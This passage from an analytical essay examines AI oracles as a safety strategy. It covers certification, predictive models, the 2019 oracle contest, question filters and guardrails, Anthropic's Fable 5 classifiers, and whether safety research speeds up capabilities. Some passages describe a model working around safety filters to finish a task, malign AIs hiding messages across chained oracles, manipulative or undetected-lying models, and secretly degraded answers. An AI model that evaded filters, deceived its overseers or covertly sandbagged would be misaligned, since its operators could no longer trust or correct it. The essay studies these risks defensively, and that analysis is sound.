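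Rejecting every action that breaks a plausible reading of a rule works well where the readings mostly agree. But nearly every action breaks some plausible reading of a rule such as "treat people fairly", so a system that followed this policy would do almost nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger against a request for a friendly AI than against a request for one that switches off. Even with the narrower request, people have to decide how to handle the cases the oracle finds.

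### Certifying other AIs

An oracle has less to do when it certifies a design that somebody else supplies. Bengio and colleagues describe a Scientist AI that examines an agent during training, generates stress tests for it, flags dangerous edge cases and suggests safer modifications. If the operators want only a verdict, the oracle can answer in a single word, which leaves it little room to manipulate anyone.

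A verdict of "unsafe" may be easier to trust than a verdict of "safe". *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI that predicts what cameras and other records would show. If it predicts that the world will look wonderful after a company releases a new agent, the agent may have improved the world or tampered with the cameras. A prediction of visible ruin doesn't have this ambiguity, so Hubinger and colleagues think people could probably rely on it to persuade the company not to release the agent. A Scientist AI is meant to answer questions about what is actually happening, beyond what cameras would show. If it works, people could trust its "safe" verdicts more nearly as much as its "unsafe" ones.

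A pass also means less when safe designs are rare. Suppose one candidate design in a thousand is safe, and the oracle passes every safe design but also wrongly passes 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. Out of a thousand candidates, about eleven pass, and only one of those is safe. Operators who kept generating designs until one passed would usually end up with an unsafe one. Certification is better suited to a few systems that people already had good independent reasons to think were safe. The 2012 restriction to less intelligent AIs also makes sense, since an examiner is more likely to foresee the tricks of a system less intelligent than itself. But the restriction rules out certifying a successor more intelligent than the oracle, which is when the operators would most want help.

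### Predicting the safety research of the future

Hubinger and colleagues would have a predictive model produce the text that human safety researchers would write under favourable conditions, rather than ask the AI for its own ideas. The operators set up these conditions in the prompt, for example with the heading of a web page from 2050, and the model generates the most probable continuation.

Hubinger and colleagues tried this idea in small trials with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means giving an AI the intended goals), it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it claimed a full solution and described what the report would cover. A predictor should produce a paper that only claims to solve the problem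 if such papers are more common than real solutions. The models also seemed to treat text dated in the future as fiction. A related model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text with reliable dates and web addresses attached, so that a model learns to rely on these labels.

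A better predictor would bring a worse problem. By 2050, malign AIs may be writing some of the research, and an accurate prediction would include their work. Asking for an astonishing result from the present day doesn't avoid this. Let h be the probability, by the model's estimate, that humans write a given paper this year, and m the probability that a hidden malign AI does. Then:

P(malign AI wrote it | the paper exists) = m / (m + h)

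If m is one in a million and h is one in a thousand, as for a good but ordinary paper, the result is about 0.1 per cent. With the same m and h at one in ten million, as for a complete solution to AI safety, it is 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why Hubinger and colleagues want operators to ask for modest advances. They weigh this danger against "timeout risk", the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe while the careful operators are asking for too little.

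One modest proposal is to imitate a single researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood, day after day. This could produce a lot of useful work, and reviewers would find it about as easy to check as anything else that researcher wrote.

### The 2019 contest

In *Contest*, Stuart Armstrong, who had led the 2012 paper, offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without adding risk. Entrants had to write questions for one of two designs. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a short list. A counterfactual oracle can write at length, but it is scored only when nobody reads its answer. For instance, a device might erase one answer in a hundred before anyone sees it. The operators then find the true answer without the oracle and score the erased one against it. The other ninety-nine answers are not scored, so the oracle has no incentive to use them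 to influence its readers.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) records that Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual design. In one of his entries, the oracle predicts the best posts that would appear on a forum for AI safety researchers during some future period if the researchers didn't see its answer. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the operators wait for the real posts and measure how closely the prediction matches them. Otherwise, the researchers get their own future work early. They could judge it as they judge any colleague's work, but it would contain nothing beyond their own abilities.

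Wei Dai shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth design with William_S, whose entry was about plans for building an aligned AI. The operators list lines of criticism of a plan, and the oracle picks one. They then spend a fixed time thinking about that line and about another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. With 64 lines to choose from, the answer carries only six bits. People do all the reasoning, but the oracle can't point out a flaw that nobody listed.

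Armstrong also paid a participant called cousin_it $150 for finding a flaw in using several oracles. If an oracle in January predicts June's posts, and those posts quote another oracle's predictions for December, a hostile AI that arises in December could pass a message back to January in two steps. The participants' eventual fix was to stop using oracles for N days whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an answer erased. That breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within a single oracle's range could still get its text into the prediction.

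### Asking about other people's agents

The operators could also ask the oracle how to avert the danger from agents that other people build, rather than how to design an agent themselves. One forum participant argued that critics of oracles tend to conflate the claim that a safe non-agentic AI is hard to build with the claim that somebody else will build agents anyway. The participant thought that if only the second claim is true, building an oracle and asking it how to respond would be an excellent plan.

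Hubinger and colleagues describe how a predictive model might answer such a question. It could compare AI policies by their likely effects, or search many possible arguments for the ones most likely to persuade other developers to slow down, postpone a release or join a single project. Neither use requires instructions for building an AI, which is an advantage over asking for a safe agent. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model could also find persuasive arguments for false conclusions, and they advise making sure a claim is true before using a model to spread it.

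### Whether the oracle makes the problem any easier

A commenter on Byrnes's post shared Yudkowsky's doubt that an oracle offers any shortcut. To the commenter, building an oracle with no hidden agent inside seems just as hard as the rest of the safety problem, and building one that can answer very technical questions about technology that doesn't exist yet would already require most of the hard work. If so, researchers might as well work on the safe agent directly.

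Byrnes answered that some ways of making an oracle safe don't carry over to agents, though he wasn't very confident of it. Hubinger and colleagues give a fuller reason. Developers have to make sure that a trained model pursues its training objective and not some other goal, and they think this is easier for prediction than for any other objective that they know of, because prediction is so simple. Prediction is also easier to reason about. They compare the choice to building a record-breaking bridge when a computer simulation favours steel but models concrete more reliably. A builder who suspects that the simulation has missed something about steel may sensibly choose concrete.

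However, Hubinger and colleagues claim to know how to align predictive models only up to the level of what some group of humans could eventually achieve without AI. On this account, the oracle saves time and may produce research that humans would not have lived to finish. In their example, the oracle predicts what a few safety researchers would discover in the years after a nuclear war, and its operators could use those discoveries without the war taking place.

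Saving time helps only if the oracle comes before the agents. Bengio's version can reuse most of today's methods and data, but according to Wiblin, training one at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. Some critics expect it to arrive too late to matter. By then, companies may already have asked their agents to design the next generation.

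## The case for answering some questions: rules, votes and filters

An oracle that explained how to build an AI that can run a company would bring someone much closer to building an unrestricted agent, while one that worked out whether a chatbot lies to its testers would not. A ban on all AI-design questions would prevent the dangerous answer but also lose the useful one. The middle view is that operators should ask some of these questions and screen out the rest, so a committee or a program has to tell them apart before an answer is released.

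### Rules for the people asking

Most of the early suggestions come from *Thinking inside the box*. It recommends asking for predictions rather than solutions to problems, keeping questions narrow, and asking for answers that people can check. For example, researchers would ask "What will this network's error be if we double the training data?" rather than "How can we halve the error?" A clearly worded prediction question has one correct answer, while a problem can have many solutions, and the oracle may pick one with side effects that nobody asked about.

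These are sensible precautions against an oracle that misunderstands people or tries to manipulate them, but they do much less about an answer that is dangerous because it is correct. Operators can still work on a problem using only predictions, by asking about candidate methods one at a time. Narrow wording doesn't help if the question is "Which of these two methods is cheaper?" A preference for checkable answers favours capabilities research, because answers about capabilities are easier to check.

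Limiting the oracle's domain, another suggestion from 2012, does more. An oracle that knows only about medicine can't design a neural network. But its operators also lose whatever it might have taught them about AI safety. AI design is also hard to exclude on its own, because it consists largely of statistics, calculus and computer engineering, which other sciences need.

The remaining rules concern who decides. The operators could publish their questions in advance, so that outsiders have time to object before there is an answer to leak. But a good question about AI design can itself be a hint, since a rival who reads "Would removing these layers cut the cost of training by nine tenths?" learns what to try next.

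The operators could also require a nine-tenths vote. Suppose there are ten voters, so that two objections sink a question, and each voter has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a particular question is dangerous. If they judge independently, the question gets through with probability:

P(0 or 1 objections) = 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15

Under a simple majority the same question would get through about 85 per cent of the time, so the high threshold makes a large difference even when individual voters are not very perceptive. But it also blocks some harmless questions, about a quarter of them if each voter mistakenly objects 10 per cent of the time.

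Real voters wouldn't be independent. Ten engineers from one laboratory would probably overlook the same dangers, and voters who want a cheaper training method might not look hard for any. The scheme would work better if some voters gained nothing from the answer.

### Questions better left unasked

*Thinking inside the box* also proposes telling the oracle not to answer if the result would be very disruptive. Its example of a question not to ask is one about a simple algorithm that could replace most professions. Such an algorithm would be a powerful AI, even if the question didn't mention AI. Because it is simple, it would also be easy to copy, and the people who read it couldn't unlearn it.

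Not asking the question is safer than asking it and relying on the oracle to withhold the answer. Suppose the operators think there is a 10 per cent chance that the algorithm exists. They ask the oracle, instructing it to say "no" if the algorithm doesn't exist and to withhold the answer if it does. If the oracle withholds the answer, they know that the algorithm exists. They don't have it yet, but they and anyone they tell now have an excellent reason to look for it.

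Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a game in which silence does this kind of damage. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. They then add an AI that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and wants to help the defender. When the defender is strong, the AI announces it and the attacker stays away. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, so the defender's average payoff drops to −3.5.

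The defender in this game would be better off if the AI could commit beforehand to saying nothing in either case. For an oracle, the equivalent is to rule out a whole category of questions before asking any of them, including those with harmless answers. A remedy that gives up fewer answers is to refuse some harmless cases at random. If the oracle withheld its answer half the time when the algorithm didn't exist, a refusal would raise the operators' estimate of the chance that it exists from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent.

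Another weakness of the instruction is that to follow it, the oracle has to consider what people will do with its answer and then choose whether to speak. An oracle that chooses its outputs by their effects on the world is partway to being an agent.

### A second copy as a guardrail

The Scientist AI's designers get around this by giving the two jobs to separate copies of the system:

1. One copy answers the question without regard to what people will do with the answer.
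2. Another copy receives the question and the answer, and estimates the probability that releasing the answer will lead to serious harm.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, ordinary software withholds the answer.

The checking copy never changes the answer, so the possible consequences don't distort the prediction. The designers also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a less capable one could read a plan for a new kind of network without understanding its purpose.

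Current agents provide another reason for the requirement, though only by analogy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly, reports rare cases of the model working around safety filters to finish a user's task. An oracle without goals would have no task to finish, but a guardrail that relies on the oracle having no goals may fail if it does have them.

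Operators have to choose the threshold. If serious harm would cost H and the answer is worth B, they should release it only when:

P(harm) × H < B, or P(harm) < B / H

If the harm would be ten thousand times as bad as the answer is good, answering is worthwhile only when the risk of harm is below about 0.01 per cent. A guardrail would have to distinguish a risk of 0.005 per cent from one of 0.02 per cent, and its developers would have almost no past disasters to check such estimates against.

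The designers would also have the guardrail reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible, because probabilities become unreliable in such cases. This would block some questions that ask for a training method in the form of a prediction, such as "Given that somebody trains a human-level AI on a laptop next month, what method did they use?" The rule doesn't cover likelier premises, such as a laboratory halving its training costs within a year.

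### Why "would this speed up dangerous AI?" is hard to score

A chemist can read a set of instructions and judge whether they would produce a nerve agent. Other chemists will mostly agree, and the judgement will still be correct next year. Developers can therefore collect thousands of labelled examples and train a filter on them.

Whether an answer speeds up dangerous AI depends on a comparison between two futures:

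added risk = P(dangerous AI | answer released) − P(dangerous AI | answer withheld)

Suppose the probability that somebody builds a dangerous AI is 10.02 per cent if the oracle answers a question and 10.00 per cent if it doesn't. A guardrail that used only the first probability would block even a pancake recipe, because the risk is about 10 per cent whether or not the oracle provides one. A guardrail that subtracted one forecast from the other would have to detect a difference of 0.02 percentage points when each forecast could easily be wrong by several points. It could estimate the difference directly instead, but that would still require information about what other researchers have already found, how soon they would find the rest, who will see the answer, and how many chips those people own. The recipient matters because the same answer might be worthless to a laboratory that has already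 solved the problem but decisive for another.

Developers also can't train the filter on past cases, because nobody has a collection of technical answers labelled by how much each one sped up the development of a dangerous AI.

In practice, a filter would probably have to go by topic. Whether something is about training large models is much easier to score than whether it is dangerous, and people can check the verdicts. Topic is a rough substitute for danger, though, because a question about training may be harmless and a dangerous answer may not mention AI at all.

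### Six questions, from safest to most dangerous

The questions below are sorted more finely, from safest to most dangerous, by how much of a working unrestricted agent each answer supplies.

| Type of answer | Example question | What a correct answer hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility proof | "Can any test guarantee that a network will never deceive us?" | The knowledge that one approach can't work |
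| Audit of an existing model | "Does our model behave differently when it detects a test?" | Facts about one system, including faults that others might exploit |
| Diagnosis of a training failure | "Why did the error stop falling in the third week?" | A stalled training run back in working order |
| Tuning recipe | "Which settings would train this model most cheaply?" | A saving on a known method, for anyone with a similar model |
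| New architecture | "What design would learn as much from a tenth of the data?" | More capability from the same resources, for many kinds of AI |
| Agent design | "How do we build an AI that can run a company?" | The training scheme, tools and goals that turn a model into an agent |

The table's order is rough and depends on circumstances. An impossibility proof can speed up a rival by steering it away from a dead end. If a billion-dollar training run has failed and nobody knows why, a diagnosis can be more useful than any tuning recipe. Agent design is at the bottom of the table because it supplies the goals and the means of acting that an oracle lacks, but a basic agent loop already takes only a few lines of code. If many people know how to build agents and lack only a more intelligent model to put in them, a new architecture would be a more dangerous answer than an agent design.

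Still, the ranking suggests a reasonable policy. Operators could allow proofs and audits, put diagnoses and tuning recipes to a vote, and refuse requests for architectures and agent designs.

They would have to watch for large questions broken into small ones. An engineer who isn't allowed to ask for a new architecture can sketch one, ask why it fails, fix the fault and ask again. Each question asks only for a diagnosis, but after fifty rounds the engineer may have the architecture. A guardrail that checks one question at a time would miss this, and the Scientist AI carries nothing over between queries, so someone would have to give the guardrail the engineer's earlier questions too.

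### The arithmetic of misses

No filter catches everything. If a filter catches each hazardous question with probability c, and its misses are independent, then out of n hazardous questions:

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − cⁿ

If a filter catches 95 per cent of hazardous questions, the chance that at least one out of 100 gets through is about 99.4 per cent. If it catches 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 9.5 per cent. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent, the filter could miss only about one hazardous question in ten thousand.

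A second, independent check reduces the risk a good deal, but the risk is still too high because nobody can take back a leaked answer. If the ten-person vote also has to approve whatever the 95 per cent filter misses, and passes 15 per cent of it, the chance of at least one leak falls from 99.4 to about 53 per cent.

Misses are rarely independent, however. A filter that misses one question about memory design will probably miss the next twenty. For a given average miss rate, this makes it more likely that the filter will miss nothing at all, but when it does fail, it lets through a whole subject. People can also search for its weak points. If each rewording of a blocked question has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries fourteen versions has about an even chance of getting an answer. Operators could counter this by limiting repeat attempts.

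How much a miss matters depends on the answer. Five leaked tuning tips that each save 2 per cent would together cut the cost of training by a little under 10 per cent, which is unwelcome but hardly decisive. A single miss is decisive when the answer is complete in itself, easy to copy, and useful to people who already have the chips. A new architecture could meet all these conditions, so a 95 per cent filter might be acceptable for tuning recipes but useless for architectures.

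Stricter filters also block more harmless questions. Suppose operators ask 10,000 questions, 100 of them hazardous, and the filter blocks 95 per cent of the hazardous questions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block 95 hazardous questions and 495 harmless ones. The operators would find that about five in six blocked questions were harmless and would be tempted to loosen the filter.

### Advice that both sides can use

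Even a perfect filter would be limited, because some answers can't help one side without helping the other. Mattsson and colleagues prove a version of this for zero-sum games, where the attacker loses whatever the defender gains.

A small example shows the idea. A defender can guard one of two gates, and an attacker can attack one. The defender's payoffs are:

| | Attack north | Attack south |
|---|---|---|
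| Guard north | 3 | 0 |
| Guard south | 1 | 2 |

The defender does best by guarding the north gate a quarter of the time, at random, which guarantees an average of 1.5 wherever the attack comes. The attacker's best reply is to attack north with the probability q that makes the defender's two options equally good:

3q = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/2

Anybody can do both calculations with two gates, but with many thousands of options, working out either side's best strategy from scratch may be too hard for both players. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, though, he can find his own just by solving a set of linear equations, which is thought to be easier.

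The theorem follows from this. It covers "generic" games, which leaves out only rare cases with exact ties, and it assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can and can also solve linear equations. Then an AI can't meet all three of these conditions:

- Its advice always lets the defender work out the best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
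- The advice is public, and everyone can interpret it.

Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because "helpful" and "harmful" have exact definitions there. They don't claim that most real conflicts are zero-sum, and the one between attackers and defenders in AI development is not. The theorem also rules out only perfect help, so advice that is merely good may still be possible. But it gives a reason to doubt that clever wording could make a published training method useful only to careful laboratories.

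Another of their results supports selective answering. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, which the AI knows and the players don't. Publicly announcing the state lets the defender win outright in two of them and the attacker win in the other two. If the AI always announces the state, the defender wins half the time, no better than with no advice. If the AI announces the state only when doing so favours the defender, and otherwise gives a message that doesn't distinguish between the other two states, the defender wins three quarters of the time. The attacker learns from the vague message that one of those two states holds, but not which one, so he can't exploit it.

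An oracle that announced audit results but said nothing about architectures would be following a similar policy. But it would have to know whom each answer favours, which brings back the scoring problem. Mattsson and colleagues also note that finding the best policy for public announcements can be computationally intractable even in simple security games.

The theorem assumes that advice is public, and this is the easiest of its conditions to avoid. Operators can check who asks the questions and keep the answers private, which is easier for an oracle with a dozen known users than for a chatbot with a billion strangers. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users or asking follow-up questions that a defender could answer more easily than an attacker, but they warn that attackers may find it worthwhile to pose as defenders. Vetting protects an answer only while it stays inside the group.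 Once the answer spreads, the advice is public and the situation fits the theorem's conditions more closely.

### When the question is pure mathematics

A mathematician might ask an oracle, "How does the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices grow with their size?" A matrix is a grid of numbers. The question has interested computer scientists for decades and doesn't mention AI, but multiplying matrices is the main operation in training a neural network, so a much faster method could make every training run cheaper.

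An AI has now answered this question. Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as about n^2.25 and no more slowly. The exponent has been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Earlier work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2.

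For matrices 10,000 numbers across, n^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than n³. It would be a mistake to conclude that training could become a thousand times cheaper. An exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out the constant that multiplies it. The ordinary school method takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications. If the new method takes C × n^2.25, it uses fewer operations only when:

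n > (C / 2)^(4/3)

With an exponent of 9/4 and C at 2,000, the new method would begin to have an advantage at matrices 10,000 across, which is within the range developers use. With the same exponent and C at 2 million, the advantage would begin at 100 million across, and a single matrix of that size would fill about 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per number.

Even if C is small, the new method might not speed up training, because AI chips contain circuits built for the ordinary method, and fast methods tend to move more data around and accumulate larger rounding errors. The methods behind the old record of 2.37 have constants so large that nobody uses them. Volker Strassen's 1969 method has a worse exponent, about 2.81, but programmers sometimes use it because it is simple and its constant is small. The proof of the exponent is no evidence for or against the new method's usefulness in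 training. To find out whether it helps, engineers would have to run it on real chips at the sizes they need and compare the times.

A topic filter that blocks questions about AI would let this one through, and an oracle limited to pure mathematics would answer it. That may be the right result, because blocking all mathematics that might someday help with AI training would block most of applied mathematics.

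The operators could also divide the question. The proof that no method can beat n^2.25 is an impossibility proof, the safest type of answer in the ranking. The faster method, if practical, would be more like a tuning recipe or a new architecture. A question like "What is the fastest way to multiply two matrices 8,192 across on this chip?" should count as an AI-design question from the start, although it too involves only mathematics and engineering.

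### What one company blocks today

AI companies have begun to limit answers about AI development. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which shows what happens when a company tries to sort AI-design questions automatically. It is only an analogy for the oracle case, because Claude can work as an agent and is not a superintelligent oracle.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and safety, describes automatic filters (classifiers) that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. The AI-development filter targets work such as designing AI chips or building the software that trains a large model on many machines. When a request triggers a filter in the company's apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the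 user. Software developers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

Operators of an oracle could copy the fallback by having a weaker model answer the AI-design questions. The person asking would then get some help but none of the strongest system's new ideas.

Anthropic originally planned to limit the help in secret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the plan's wording before the company replaced it. Fable 5 would have kept answering, but Anthropic would have made it less effective by methods such as rewriting the user's prompt or steering the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and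 Anthropic switched to the visible version a day after the launch.

Secret limits would be even worse in an oracle. Its operators consult it because they trust its answers. If it sometimes gave deliberately poor answers without telling them, they would have reason to doubt all the others, including its warnings about safety.

Anthropic gives safety as its reason. It worries about speeding up other developers who would build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it says it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. Competition is also a factor. The filters help enforce the company's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and a heading elsewhere in the same document calls them "competitive use safeguards". The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* suggests that the motive may be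 a mixture of safety and competition, and considers it legitimate either way.

A rule meant only to slow down AI development would also bind the company that wrote it. Anthropic reports that its own staff make extensive use of Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed instead to forbid the leading laboratory to use its best model for frontier AI work and let everybody else use it. His rule would keep the leader from pulling further ahead, but it would help the others catch up, including any with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's rule restricts the others while its own staff keep using the model, and is easier to defend the more one trusts Anthropic.

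The filters also make mistakes. Shortly after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI, though the model later answered it normally. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical programming tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and finished on the older model. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, against 88 per cent for Mythos 5. These figures cover all the filters together, and some of the refusals may have been justified. Anthropic says it put wide coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

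A request that the filter misses probably matters less with Claude than it would with a superintelligent oracle, because someone building a frontier model with Claude's help needs answers to a long series of questions. A filter that stops most of them still slows the work.

It is less clear that Anthropic has drawn the line in a sensible place. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research "seems extremely blurry, if it exists at all", and that much of the technical work on AI safety lies along it. For example, a researcher testing whether a new training method makes models more honest may first have to build training software, and a filter might be unable to distinguish their request for help from a competitor's.

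## Whether safety answers can be separated from capability answers

Operators who ask an oracle for a safe successor, or who allow only some AI-design questions, need answers that improve safety much more than they improve capability. Otherwise, asking only about safety would still speed up the development that worries them.

Safety answers can be useful without being completely separate from capability answers. An answer that made models half as likely to deceive people and 1 per cent more capable would be a good trade. People disagree about whether such answers are more typical than bad trades, such as an answer that made models 1 per cent less deceptive and twice as capable. The evidence comes from today's models and applies to an oracle only by analogy.

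### How safety research can raise capability

The best-known example is training on human feedback. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it from about 2017 as a way to make AI systems do what people want. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a separate network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly.

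OpenAI used the method for its InstructGPT models, published in 2022. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a commentary from the time, noted that a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers performed as well as one with 175 billion, and recommended the work even to people who cared only about capability. The comparison was based largely on which answers people liked, so it doesn't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. But the small model was much more useful for its size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year. People still dispute how much the method contributed to ChatGPT's success, because training on good example conversations might have worked nearly as well.

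Much of what people want from a safe model, such as following instructions and not making things up, is also what customers pay for. A commenter on the forum post *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* went further, claiming that "any effective alignment research is very powerful capability research, almost by definition". On this view, being able to steer a powerful AI is itself a capability. That goes too far, because a model that reliably refuses to help with weapons is easier to control but does less for its users.

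Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a neural network, can also help by showing engineers why a design works, which may let them get the same result with less computation. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Designs called state space models avoid this steep increase but used to be worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) investigated why with small tests, one of which drew on Anthropic's research into "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier passage and copy what came after it. In a related test, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer "2". Attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space designs scored 86 and 78. The researchers then built a new state space design, H3, to improve on those scores,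 and it reached 99.8.

*Interpretability externalities case study*, another forum post, presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It adds that the work on a later architecture, Hyena, also credited interpretability research. A more recent survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), describes ways to adapt a model to new tasks by locating the parts that matter and updating less than 1 per cent of its weights.

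These gains are fairly modest, and one commenter on the H3 post thought interpretability was still "reasonably far from being dangerous to capabilities". *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous* mostly agrees about the present, but argues that the field would probably come across serious capability improvements before it understood AI well enough to make a real difference to safety. The safety benefit is also uncertain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most important failures that ordinary testing misses.

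A proof of safety can add to the danger without making anything more capable, because it removes a reason not to build the design. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a laboratory will build a certain agent, and a 20 per cent chance that the agent, once built, causes a catastrophe. An oracle then proves that the agent will accept shutdown. This cuts the danger from the agent to 5 per cent, but the laboratory is now 90 per cent likely to build it:

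risk without the proof = 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 per cent

risk with the proof = 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent

The agent is four times safer, but the total risk is slightly higher. If the laboratory had been 90 per cent likely to build the agent anyway, the same proof would have cut the risk from 18 per cent to 4.5 per cent. So whether the proof helps depends on how much safety worries were holding the laboratory back.

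### Why some safety answers may help only with safety

The opposing argument starts from work that doesn't change a model. An evaluation that reveals whether a model lies doesn't change what the model can do. A program that checks proofs can reject a bad design, and an impossibility proof can rule out an option, but neither supplies a method that works.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) turns this kind of reasoning into a checklist for researchers. Its questions include whether a project would advance general goals such as prediction, efficiency or planning, and whether it improves safety only as a consequence of improving capability. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which describes a way to influence a model by adjusting its internal activity, includes a completed copy. According to that copy, the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so general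 capability doesn't broadly improve.

That is a reasonable answer, but researchers who fill in such a form are judging their own work. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* warned that most of the ways research might help safety haven't happened yet, so people can argue for whatever conclusion they like and will tend to conclude that their own project does more good than harm.

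Evaluations can also aid capabilities research. A test of whether an agent could run a company unaided would help operators detect danger, but capabilities researchers could use it to measure their progress.

### Two sample answers

Suppose the operators ask, "How can we tell when our model states something that it has internally marked as false?" The oracle describes a lie detector, a formula that reads the activity in one layer of the network and flags such statements. They also ask, "How can we get an agent to keep to its instructions throughout a month-long task?" and the oracle describes a training method.

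The lie detector mostly supports the view that safety answers can be separated from capability answers. It gives the operators facts about a model without making the model more capable. Engineers could misuse it by rewarding the model whenever the detector doesn't flag a lie. That might produce a more accurate and more saleable model, or one that has learned to lie without being detected. But engineers would have to choose to use the detector this way, and the operators could forbid it.

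The training method supports the argument that safety answers can't be separated from capability answers. An agent that forgets its instructions after a week is dangerous and nearly worthless, so fixing this fault makes it both safer and much more useful, even if nobody misuses the method.

A design for a safe successor has to describe a system that works well enough to be worth building, so it is much closer to the training method than to the lie detector. Entanglement between safety and capability answers is therefore a bigger problem for operators who want a successor than for those who only want their existing models audited.

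### Safety gain at a fixed level of capability

Measurement could replace some of this argument. The quantity of interest is how much safer a method makes models that are otherwise equally capable:

safety gain at capability c = average safety score with the method − average safety score without it, both for models with capability score c

Few models will have exactly the same capability score, so researchers would have to estimate the gain. They could take a range of models, train each one with and without the method, test all of them for safety (S) and general capability (C), and fit the equation:

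S = a + b × C + g × M

M is 1 for models trained with the method and 0 for the others. The number b is how much safety usually changes with each point of capability, and g is the safety gain at fixed capability.

For example, suppose a method raises a model's safety score from 50 to 62 and its capability score from 60 to 64. If b is 0.5, the extra capability accounts for 2 of the 12 points gained in safety, and g is the remaining 10. The researchers should also report the 4-point rise in capability, because g would still be 10 for a method that raised safety by 30 points and capability by 40, which is the kind of answer cautious operators want to avoid.

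Small samples can make such estimates badly misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two tests of agent safety on seven models and found an apparent trade-off, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

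They also adjusted for capability, measured by scores on two tests of academic knowledge, and then detected no link between three safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. This is only limited evidence that safety can be separated from capability, because with about 20 models they could have missed a fairly large effect.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this question prominent, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it used models from 2024 and earlier. The researchers suspected that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single score for each model, using the weighted sum that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then measured how closely each safety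 test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| Recognising what is ethical | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
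| Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% to 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, and Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which ones did. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

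The choice of formula alone could determine how strongly calibration correlated with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. On the same language test, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 20.1 per cent. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often.

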